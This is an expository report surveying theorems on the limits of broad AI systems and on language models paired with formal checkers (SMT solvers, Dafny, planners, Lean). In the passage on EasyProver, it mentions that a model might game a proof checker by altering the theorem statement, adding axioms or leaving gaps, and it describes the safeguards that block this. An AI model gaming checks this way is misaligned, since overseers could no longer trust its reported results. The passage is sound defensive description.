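The result depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language also runs in another if an interpreter comes with it, so changing languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. A few thousand extra bits hardly matter for a string of many millions of bits, but they matter a great deal for Floridi's inequality because k is less than one bit.

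No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because the program printing that string would be far shorter than a billion bits. Upper limits are easier to find, since a string's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it.

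In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) argued that engineers and regulators can't use a limit that contains an incomputable quantity, and that nobody could test, prove or disprove the conjecture. He also objected that Floridi treats certainty and scope as properties of the machine alone, when they depend on the people and surroundings it works with. In the home-sale question, for example, even perfect tax rules give the wrong answer if the user forgets to mention an earlier sale.

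Both objections limit the inequality's practical use, but neither shows that it is false. Immediato was wrong that nobody could disprove it. Even if K is incomputable for individual strings, one can prove general facts about it, and four months later he used two such facts to refute the conjecture.

### Immediato's refutation

Floridi doesn't specify which of two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity he means, so *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) gives a separate argument for each.

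Prefix complexity allows only programs that mark their own end, so no valid program can be the beginning of another. The empty program, which has a length of zero, is the beginning of every program. If it were valid, no other program could be, and the computer would be useless. Every valid program therefore has at least one bit, which makes K(I) and K(O) at least 1 each. So for every system,

S(M) ≥ 2.

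The conjecture limits C × S to at most k, which is less than 1. Since S is at least 2, a perfect system, with C = 1, breaks this limit. So does any imperfect system with C above k/2, which is less than one half. If the conjecture were true, every AI system, including a pocket calculator, would have some input that it gets wrong more than half the time.

Plain complexity has no rule about where programs end, so the empty program may be valid and the minimum of 2 disappears. Immediato shows instead that S has no maximum:

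1. Choose any number T. There are fewer than 2ᵀ⁺¹ programs of at most T bits, but infinitely many finite sets, so some set has a complexity greater than T.
2. Let this set be the system's output set O, and choose any finite input set I.
3. Choose any specification that assigns a correct output in O to each input.
4. Let the system be a table of those correct outputs.

The system never makes a mistake, so C is 1. Since S is greater than T, the product of C and S is also greater than T.

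Immediato states this result for a k between 0 and 1, as in the conjecture, but the argument rules out any finite k. For a proposed limit of a million, T could be a million. The argument also works for prefix complexity, because only finitely many prefix programs have at most T bits.

Changing the measure of certainty doesn't help either. Immediato proves that the inequality fails for any measure of accuracy that gives a perfect system a score of 1, which includes average accuracy. He also points out that S is in bits while k has no unit. Rescaling S to between 0 and 1 would remove that mismatch but wouldn't make the conjecture true. With S/(S + 1), for example, a perfect system with a scope of 99 bits would score 0.99, and larger scopes would bring the score arbitrarily close to 1.

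Floridi's best defence is probably the phrase "sufficiently expressive", which he uses to exclude trivial devices. He could argue that a lookup table isn't an AI system in any interesting sense. Immediato replies that Floridi never defines the phrase, and that excluding all such finite systems would also exclude the kind of symbolic system the conjecture is supposed to explain. The defence fails against the argument from prefix complexity, because there S is at least 2 for every system, however expressive. Raising k above 2 would avoid that argument, but the argument from unlimited scope would still apply.

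The refutation is a ten-page preprint by a single author, submitted in December 2025, and it doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. Neither Floridi nor anyone else seems to have published a reply. The lack of peer review matters less than it would for a long proof, because the argument uses only textbook facts and a reader can check every step.

### A phone directory with more scope than a chatbot

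Immediato's arguments don't depend on whether S is a good measure of breadth. Applying the definition to a language model suggests that it isn't.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and accepts any sequence of up to a million of them. The number of possible inputs has about 5.3 million digits, but the short phrase "all sequences of up to a million tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000" describes the whole set. A Python program of about 100 characters, or 800 bits, would print every sequence and stop, although running it would take far longer than the age of the universe. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) gives the general rule that the number of bits needed to describe the set of all n-bit strings grows only with the logarithm of n.

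If the output set is also all such sequences, the same program describes it, and S is at most about 1,600 bits.

Suppose a phone directory gives each of a million customers a random ten-digit number. There are about 2 to the power of 14.7 million ways to choose a million different numbers from ten billion. By the counting argument above, a typical choice has a complexity of about 14.7 million bits. The directory therefore has about 9,000 times the scope of the language model, even before counting the customers' names.

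Floridi might answer that the model's real input set contains only meaningful requests, a set much harder to describe than the set of all possible sequences. Restricting the inputs this way would raise S, so a system could gain scope by accepting fewer requests, even though greater scope ordinarily means accepting more.

Measuring scope by the number of possible inputs would be closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but the proposed trade-off would still fail. A correct program for sorting lists of up to a million whole numbers accepts an enormous number of inputs and has a certainty of 1. It doesn't cover unrelated domains, though, and neither K(I) nor the number of inputs measures that kind of breadth.

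The definition of certainty causes a different problem. C depends entirely on the worst input, so a single prompt on which the model always fails makes C zero. C × S is then also zero, and the inequality holds whatever S is. Such a prompt almost certainly exists for a real language model, perhaps one asking for the product of two 500-digit numbers without a calculator.

The inequality would therefore be true of nearly every language model, but only because 0 ≤ k. A model that failed on one strange prompt would have the same certainty as a model that failed on every prompt. Someone choosing an assistant for tax questions would learn nothing from the inequality.

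C isn't defined for some requests, because Floridi's formula needs one correct output for every input. Many condolence letters to the aunt would be acceptable, for example. The customer records with shared surnames have a milder version of this problem. Replacing the single correct output with a set of acceptable outputs would solve it for the records, but not for the letter, because nobody can specify that set.

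The formula also has no separate term for abstention. If a tax program declines a chemistry question, the refusal counts as an error unless Spec names it as the correct output. Elsewhere in the article, Floridi recommends that evaluators report coverage and confidence as a pair. This would be more informative than C × S, and it is close to how researchers on abstention already compare systems.

### The cost of obtaining a specification

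Immediato proves that a system can have any amount of scope, as Floridi defines it, and never make a mistake. He does this by assuming that the system equals Spec. He doesn't explain how anyone would find out what Spec contains, but he doesn't need to in order to refute the proposed law.

A developer needs to know the correct answers to fill in the table. Someone could do this for the home-sale question with fixed wording, because the statute determines every answer. A table covering every request that a language model accepts may exist in the mathematical sense, at least where "correct" has a meaning, but nobody knows what to write in it.

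The part of the proposed law that still holds is that specification and proof take more work as scope grows. Floridi makes the stronger claim that deductive verification fails to scale beyond comparatively simple domains. To state the weaker claim properly, we need a better measure of scope than K(I) + K(O).

One candidate is the complexity of the specification. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) defines Kolmogorov complexity for functions as well as strings, so K(Spec) is the length of the shortest program that computes the correct output for each input. Sorting has a low K(Spec), although it covers a vast number of lists. The tax code has a much higher K(Spec) because it contains many separate rules and exceptions. The random phone directory still has a high K(Spec) because it must include every number, so K(Spec) doesn't measure how useful the result is.

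K(Spec) also sets a minimum length for any written specification. Suppose a specification determines exactly one output for each input, and a program can check whether a given output is the right one. A very slow program can then compute the answer by trying every possible output until one passes the check. To sort a list, it would try every possible order. This program consists of the specification plus a few lines for the search, so the specification can't be much shorter than K(Spec).

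When domains have nothing in common, their complexities roughly add up. French family benefits took 1,500 lines in Catala, so a hundred unrelated domains of the same complexity would need about 150,000. Related domains would need fewer, because they can share general rules, as in Cyc.

150,000 lines is not a large amount of software, so length alone doesn't prevent a formally specified system from becoming broad. Working out what the lines should contain and checking that they are right takes more effort than writing them, and that effort is why Project Halo's textbook pages were so expensive. Connecting domains adds more work when their terms have to agree.

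Proving that a program meets its specification can take much more work than writing the specification. The specification for sorting has only two conditions, but a proof that a program sorts correctly has to cover every step of the program. Verification can also become harder while the specification stays the same, as it did for the image classifier when its developer widened it.

These examples support the claim that specification takes more effort as scope grows, but they don't show how fast the effort rises, and none of them implies a fixed limit. The effort also depends on who writes the specification. K(Spec) sets the same minimum length for a tax lawyer and a language model, but it doesn't determine how much effort each line takes. The condolence letter doesn't have a specification yet, so we can't measure the effort of writing one.

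## What theorems say about broad predictors and generators

Floridi offered no proof of his inequality, but other researchers have proved limits on programs that predict, check or generate across a very wide range. Each theorem depends on exact assumptions, and most of the tasks they rule out are much harder than answering requests about tax, chemistry and condolence. Even so, writers often cite these theorems as reasons why a broad system can't also be reliable.

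### A sequence that defeats any predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could learn to predict every sequence of bits that a program can generate. A predictor reads the bits so far, predicts the next one, and always halts. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

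Even so, no predictor learns every such sequence. To defeat a given predictor, run it and always write down the opposite of what it predicts. Take a predictor that repeats the last bit and starts with 0:

1. It predicts 0, so the first bit is 1.
2. It now predicts 1, so the second bit is 0.
3. It now predicts 0, so the third bit is 1.

The result is 101010…, and every prediction is wrong. A predictor that repeats the second-to-last bit would learn this sequence, but the same procedure produces another sequence that this predictor always gets wrong. If a predictor chooses at random, the procedure writes down whichever bit the predictor is less likely to choose, so the predictor does no better than tossing a coin.

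The defeating sequence can't be much more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it with a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing each prediction. Let K be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. If the sequence ω defeats the predictor p, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p. Now suppose that p learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n. It doesn't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n. It follows that

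K(p) > n − c.

Legg also constructs a predictor of all sequences up to complexity n whose own complexity is only slightly above n, so the minimum complexity for such a predictor is about n.

This doesn't prevent a simple predictor from learning some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns a sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. It makes about half a million mistakes on the random bits, but Legg's definition allows those.

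### Predictors whose power nobody can prove

Legg's other main result concerns proofs about such predictors. Given a consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that never lead to a contradiction) and a number n, we can write a program that goes through the system's proofs until it finds one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. The program then prints that predictor and stops.

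This search program is short. It contains the rules of the formal system, which take a fixed number of bits, and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. If n is 1,000,000, it takes about 20 bits, and if everything else takes 1,000 bits, the whole program has about 1,020. But any predictor it prints must have a complexity of about a million bits, and a program this short can't print something that complex, so the search never finds a proof.

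The same contradiction arises for every n above some threshold, which Legg estimates is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. Above the threshold, predictors with this power exist, but the formal system can't prove that any specific predictor has it. Legg concludes that developing very general prediction methods must at some point become mainly experimental.

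The theorem covers only one property, learning in the limit every sequence up to a given complexity. A complex program can have other properties that are easy to prove. For example, the random phone directory from the discussion of Floridi's inequality has a complexity of about 14.7 million bits, far above Legg's threshold, yet it is easy to prove that a program for looking up numbers in it always stops and returns ten digits.

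Only sequences that are infeasible to compute require a complex predictor, and nobody will meet those in practice. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, at least from some n on. This predictor is far too slow to use, since after 100 bits it would run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. But its existence shows that the large size of language models must have other causes, such as the number of separate facts they store and the need to answer quickly.

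### Rice's theorem and programs written with a proof

Most developers want proofs of more ordinary properties, such as that a function sorts correctly. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide such a property for all programs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) explains that the theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack.

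Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. For any program H and any input to it, we could write a new program that runs H on that input, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list by a correct method. The new program sorts correctly exactly when H stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether H stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

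The theorem is about a procedure that must be right about every program, including programs designed to be difficult. For example, a sorting program might begin by searching for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program ever starts sorting, but a sorting function doesn't need to include this search.

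A developer who writes a program together with its proof, as in Djinnlang, avoids the problem. The developer can choose a program that is easy to reason about, and the proof checker only has to check the proof it receives. The checker is sound, but it is not complete because it rejects correct programs that come without a valid proof. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for all programs.

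The theorem also doesn't explain why language models are hard to verify. A model with a fixed size and a limit on the length of its input and output always stops, and someone could in principle test it on every possible input. But that would take too much computation, and for requests like the condolence letter, there is no specification to check the output against.

### What no-free-lunch theorems average over

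The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, compare learning methods by their average performance over all possible problems. Suppose a method has to label three new cases "yes" or "no". There are eight possible sets of correct labels. If all eight are equally likely regardless of the earlier cases, every method gets 1.5 labels right on average.

Almost all the problems in the average have no pattern, for the same reason that almost no strings of bits can be compressed much. Tax liability and salt concentration follow rules, so a method that looks for regularities can do well on both, although it will do badly on patternless problems that nobody needs to solve. The theorems show that a learner has to make some assumption about its problems, but not that each domain requires a different one.

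### Generating from an unknown language

A system that writes text only has to produce something valid, which can be much easier than predicting the exact next word of somebody else's text. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this task as a game. The players have a finite or infinite list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears.

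After each step, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some step on, all its outputs belong to the secret language. The adversary never reveals whether an output belongs to the language.

In an older version of the game, the algorithm has to name the secret language. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible in general, and a list of sets of integers is enough to show why. Let the candidates be "all integers from 0 upward", "all integers from −1 upward", "all integers from −2 upward" and so on, together with "all integers". For any algorithm, the adversary can proceed like this:

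1. It lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm names "from 0 upward". This must happen at some point, because "from 0 upward" may be the secret language.
2. It then lists −1 and continues upward until the algorithm names "from −1 upward".
3. It lists −2, and goes on in the same way for ever.

The adversary eventually lists every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the algorithm has named a wrong language infinitely often and so never settles on that answer.

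The algorithm can easily generate from these languages by always outputting the largest number so far plus one. That number belongs to every candidate, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify the secret language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm generates in the limit for every list of languages numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, their algorithm considers only the first t languages and sets aside those that conflict with the examples. A remaining language is "critical" if every earlier remaining language contains it. The algorithm generates from the last critical language.

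To see why this works, suppose the secret language is number z on the list. Any earlier language that lacks one of the secret language's strings is ruled out once the adversary reveals that string. Only finitely many languages come before number z, so the secret language is critical from some step onward. All later critical languages on the list are subsets of it, so generating from them is safe, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out.

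In the integer example, suppose "all integers" comes first on the list and the smallest number seen so far is −3. The critical languages are then "all integers" and "from −3 upward". Once the algorithm has gone far enough down the list, it generates from the second. Its outputs are valid whichever language is the secret one. But if the secret language is "all integers", the algorithm always leaves out every number below the smallest it has seen.

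The theorem doesn't specify when the mistakes stop. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an algorithm that stops making mistakes after a number of different examples that depends on the list and the secret language, but not on the order of the examples. Even then, someone who doesn't know the secret language can't tell whether the algorithm has seen enough. The algorithm also needs more information than Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, which only has to find out whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that this isn't enough for the stronger guarantee. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies the game for algorithms with limited memory.

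### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may end up generating from smaller and smaller parts of the secret language, and asked whether this is unavoidable. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show that some loss of breadth is usually unavoidable. In their version, the examples come at random from the secret language. They call a generator consistent if it eventually can't produce invalid strings or repeat its examples, and say it has breadth if it eventually can produce every valid string outside its examples.

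They prove that if naming the secret language is impossible for a list, no generator in a large class achieves both on that list. The class includes every program that writes one token at a time, including language models.

The proof shows that a generator with both properties would solve the naming problem. Its possible outputs, together with the examples, would make up exactly the secret language, so a program could use them to identify the right candidate. The program would need a way to test whether the generator could ever produce a given string, and such a test exists for generators that write token by token.

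In the integer example, the adversary's earlier strategy works again. While the adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, the generator must eventually stop being able to produce negative numbers, because they are invalid if the language is "from 0 upward". The adversary then reveals −1 and waits until the generator can't produce anything below −1. If this continues forever, the secret language is "all integers", but the generator has lost breadth infinitely often. A generator that keeps all the negative numbers avoids this, but it produces invalid outputs if the language is "from 0 upward".

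Weaker definitions don't remove the conflict. Charikar and Pabbaraju let the generator produce finitely many invalid strings after the examples stop, and they count the examples and earlier outputs towards its coverage. They still find a list for which the task is impossible. In an example that uses the integers, the generator fails because at each stage it can include only finitely many of the infinitely many negative numbers it would need.

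In these theorems, "breadth" means being able to produce every valid output, not covering unrelated domains. A model that could write a million good condolence letters but not one particular good letter would lack it. The impossibility also requires an infinite list of candidates. If the integer list stopped at "from −1,000 upward" but still included "all integers", an algorithm could always choose the smallest candidate that fits the examples, and it would eventually be exactly right.

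Partial breadth is also possible. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei later designed an algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes and still covers a substantial part of the secret language.

Negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, remove the conflict. Suppose the adversary must eventually reveal every integer and say whether it belongs to the secret language. The algorithm can guess "all integers" until the first invalid number appears. If none ever appears, that guess is right. If the first invalid number is −7, the secret language must be one of the seven that start at an integer from −6 to 0, and the labels of −6 to −1 determine which one.

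Gold proved that labels of this kind make naming possible for every countable list of languages. Kalavasis and colleagues use his result to build a generator with both consistency and breadth. They see this as evidence that human feedback is useful after a model's initial training, since people can mark outputs as bad. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because the theorem assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label, while people judge only a tiny share of what a model could write and sometimes judge wrongly.

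### Errors from imitating a finite text

The results on generation in the limit do not cover how often a model makes mistakes after finite training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate for base models, models that have only learnt to imitate text. They divide all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors.

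They then compare generating statements with recognising valid ones. In a recognition test, half of the statements come from the source of the training text and half are errors chosen at random. The model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If r is the share of statements that it classifies wrongly, then

error rate ≥ 2r − V/E − δ.

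The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives the accepted statements and the total probability that the source of the training text gives them.

A short calculation explains the bound. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a share a of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least a. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share b of the training source. If δ is zero, the model must give a total probability of b to the statements it rejects. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements account for at most V/E of this total, and rejected errors account for the rest. The error rate is therefore at least a + b − V/E. Errors and valid statements each make up half of the test, so r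 is the average of a and b, and a + b equals 2r.

This matters most for facts without a pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can't recognise the right date for someone whose birthday is missing from the training text. To estimate how common such cases are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Turing, which counts the facts that occur only once. Let s be the share of the N training examples that state a birthday found nowhere else in the text. With 364 wrong dates for each person, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

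error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 19% when s is 20% and there are a billion examples. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8% because the correction terms are larger.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no mistakes, which is consistent with the bound because δ measures miscalibration. If the training text usually gives a date when it discusses a birthday, a model that never gives one is badly calibrated. Its δ is therefore large, and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero or below.

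Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful exception, a program that could use a database of answers and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, so they reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models. In this report's terms, the program is a formally specified system that abstains outside its domains.

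Further training could teach a broad model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn nothing, guessing can only help. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined work this way, including Humanity's Last Exam. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability q then has an expected score of

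q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. The AA-Omniscience test, which deducts one point, corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score. Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which models trained under such a rule made fewer mistakes.

The birthday bound doesn't apply to answers that follow from a rule, so it sets no minimum error rate for salt concentrations. The framework also defines errors using only the prompt and the response, so it excludes errors that arise because the user left out a fact, such as an earlier home sale.

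Papers also define "error" differently. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of the bound. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on their framework, explains that a fact in that framework is any statement the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true.

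### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A system can avoid false answers by abstaining, but Panigrahy and Sharan prove that it must then sometimes abstain on problems that people can solve. They call a system accurate if every answer it gives is right, which they relate to reliability and, in some situations, to safety. A system is trusted if some group of people assumes it is accurate, and it has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. Under these definitions, no system can have all three properties.

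The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. Assume that A itself always gives a verdict or abstains, and let G be a program that asks A for its verdict on G. If the verdict is "always stops", G runs for ever. Otherwise G stops at once. The proof then has three steps:

1. If A answered "always stops", G would run for ever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
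2. Since A doesn't give this answer, G stops.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and prove that G stops, but A can't say so.

In this version, people could also run G and watch it stop. The full proof doesn't assume that A always finishes, and its counterpart to G has to stop on infinitely many inputs. Running the program can't confirm that, so people need the assumption that A is accurate.

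Similar results hold under weaker requirements. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and, unless it abstains, estimates a program's probability of stopping to within 0.25 of the true value. For any such system, there is a program that can be proved to stop with at least 99% probability, but on which the system always abstains. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the main theorem to the kinds of property Rice's theorem covers, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

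The result depends largely on a strict definition of human-level reasoning, under which a system fails if it misses a single problem. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A second system could also correctly report that G stops, although someone could then write a new program that does the opposite of what that system reports.

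The same trick works on people. Suppose a program asks Anna whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops if she says no or declines to answer. Anna can't correctly say that it will stop, but a colleague who knows she will decline can. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

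None of the five requests in the running conversation depends on the assistant's own verdict in this way. An accurate assistant could calculate the tax and the concentration, repair the sorting function and abstain on G. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that self-reference may become more plausible as systems become more general. For example, a developer might ask an assistant to verify software that calls the same assistant. But the proof's contradiction would arise only if the software used the assistant's verdict to make that verdict false.

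## Language models that write formal statements for a checker

The program that Kalai and colleagues describe never hallucinates, but it can answer only a fixed set of questions. A language model could widen that set by translating each new request into a formal language, so that a separate program can work out or check the answer. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) lists several such early systems. In one of them, LINC, a model translates a problem into first-order logic and a theorem prover does the reasoning. In another, people write the rules and the model translates only the input. A third adds modules that correct errors.

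The checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement it receives. If autoformalisation changes the meaning of a request, the system can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### The tax question as formulas

Suppose the user has confirmed that they owned the house for the three years they lived in it. A language model could translate the question and a simplified version of section 121 like this:

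- eligible ↔ (owned ≥ 24 ∧ lived ≥ 24 ∧ ¬soldBefore)
- eligible → taxable = max(gain − 250,000, 0)
- ¬eligible → taxable = gain
- gain = 280,000, owned = 36, lived = 36

The first line gives the conditions for the exclusion. Periods are in months, and "soldBefore" means another sale in the previous two years. The next two lines give the taxable amount with and without the exclusion, and the last line contains the user's facts.

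The model proposes $30,000 as the answer, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks it. The solver looks for values that make a set of formulas true together, and the formulas can contain arithmetic as well as "and", "or" and "not". To test the answer, the system adds its opposite, taxable ≠ 30,000, to the formulas. If the solver still finds values that make them all true, the answer doesn't follow from the rules and facts.

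Here it finds some, with soldBefore true, eligible false, and taxable equal to 280,000. The system returns this counterexample to the model, which asks the user about earlier sales. The user says there were none, so the model adds ¬soldBefore. Now no values satisfy all the formulas, which proves that the taxable amount is $30,000 under these rules and facts. The model then puts the result into words.

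Only the solver's step is guaranteed to be correct. The model could have written the rules incorrectly, misread the user's facts, or worded the result badly. Returning errors to the model helps with formulas that the solver can't parse or that don't determine an answer, but a well-formed formula with the wrong limit, like the $520,000 in the earlier example, produces no error.

### The sorting function in Dafny

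Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the postcondition next to the program, and Dafny turns both into formulas for an SMT solver. For the sorting request, the postcondition is that the output is in order and contains every value exactly as often as the input does.

Suppose the user's function sorts two halves of a list and then merges them, but skips any value equal to the one it just wrote. The model translates the function into Dafny, and the verifier reports that it can't prove the condition about repeated values. The model removes the skip, but the verifier may still fail because it needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after each pass through a loop. Here, the values written so far and those still waiting in the two halves must together make up the input. The verifier checks that this holds at the start and that each pass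 preserves it. At the end no values are waiting, so the output contains exactly the values of the input. A similar invariant is used to prove that the output is in order.

The proof covers every possible list, but only for the Dafny version of the program. If the user works in Python, the system has to translate the program back, and an error in this step could reintroduce a bug. Some translation failures are visible. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind on one set of problems, and 209 of the 9,731 programs that Dafny had accepted failed to compile to Python.

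### Solvers, planners and proof assistants

The SMT solver can work on any domain that someone has described in its formulas, so it needs no built-in knowledge of tax or sorting. Two other kinds of engine are similarly general.

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates the usual input language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), with a delivery problem. One file describes the actions, such as driving a truck between two connected cities. Another describes the task, in which a truck in Paris must deliver a package to London. The planner might return "load the package, drive to London, unload the package". The same planner can control lifts or solve puzzles if given different files. A separate validator can check a plan by testing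 whether each action is allowed and whether the last one achieves the goal.

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts definitions, a statement and a proof, and checks the proof. Lean can express far more mathematics than an SMT solver can usually handle automatically, but somebody has to find the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave language models equivalent specifications in Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. The models did best with Dafny, where an SMT solver automates much of the proof.

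These engines remove the need to build a new reasoning program for each domain, as Cycorp often did, but each domain still needs its own formulas.

### Language models against classical planners

A language model can also search for the answer itself instead of leaving that to the engine. Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains, including puzzles and deliveries. The models received the PDDL files and had no tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task, and a validator checked the models' plans. In a second version of the test, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, which removes clues that a language model can use but doesn't affect a classical planner.

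| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward and concluded that the models still needed classical planners for consistent performance. The newer results weaken that conclusion, though Gemini's lead was small and depended on the domain. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A system that ran both and kept any valid plan would have solved at least 279 of the 360 tasks.

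Gemini may have seen similar problems in training. In its reasoning, it identified four of the eight domains even with random names. But across the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones.

The validator makes the system sound by rejecting every invalid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model may fail to find a plan that exists. The language models also used far more computing power than the planners. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while the planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds.

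The model can also reduce the work by writing one program for a whole domain. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) found that such programs could compete with classical planners on easy domains.

### Mathematics and programs proved in Lean

Finding proofs in Lean used to take a lot of expert work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* describes EasyProver, a system that uses an off-the-shelf language model without extra training. The model can pass parts of a proof to copies of itself. Each copy starts with an empty conversation and returns only its result, such as a proved lemma or a counterexample. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies.

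A model might make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement, adding an axiom, or leaving a gap that Lean accepts as a placeholder. EasyProver therefore fixes the statement in advance, and a separate program rejects any proof that contains a gap or uses an axiom outside a permitted list.

EasyProver proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers can't rule out that the model had seen informal solutions to some of these problems, but the proofs would be valid either way. A more important limitation for our question is that the problems were already in Lean, so the results don't show how well the system translates ordinary requests into formal statements.

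The results for programs were nearly as good. On VERINA, a set of 189 verification tasks, EasyProver settled every one by proving either the statement or its negation. The best single-attempt result in the 2025 paper that introduced VERINA was 4.9%. On 600 tasks from industrial software, EasyProver proved 588 statements and refuted nine. A refutation is also useful because it shows that the program or its specification contains a mistake.

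*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports similar progress in Dafny, on a test where models restore missing hints, such as loop invariants, without changing the specification. The best single model completed about 89% of the programs, and about 96% were completed by at least one model.

To find harder problems, EasyProver's developers had a language model write Rust programs, which another tool translated into Lean. The proofs have to deal with practical details, such as numbers that become too large for fixed-size integers. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of statements about special cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which presumably describe more of a program's behaviour. The developers didn't test the same model with Lean alone, so it isn't clear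 how much EasyProver's design contributed.

### Verified programs with weak specifications

The program that always returns an empty list passed its proof because its specification was weak. In other cases, the verifier has even less to check. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny programs that a compiler then turns into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification. For most of the accepted programs, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program finishes, but not that its output was right.

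The programs themselves passed the benchmark's ordinary tests in 92.6% of attempts. The missing postconditions don't show that the model couldn't write them, because the example in its instructions had none either. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, so the 1.9% figure understates how many programs had useful guarantees.

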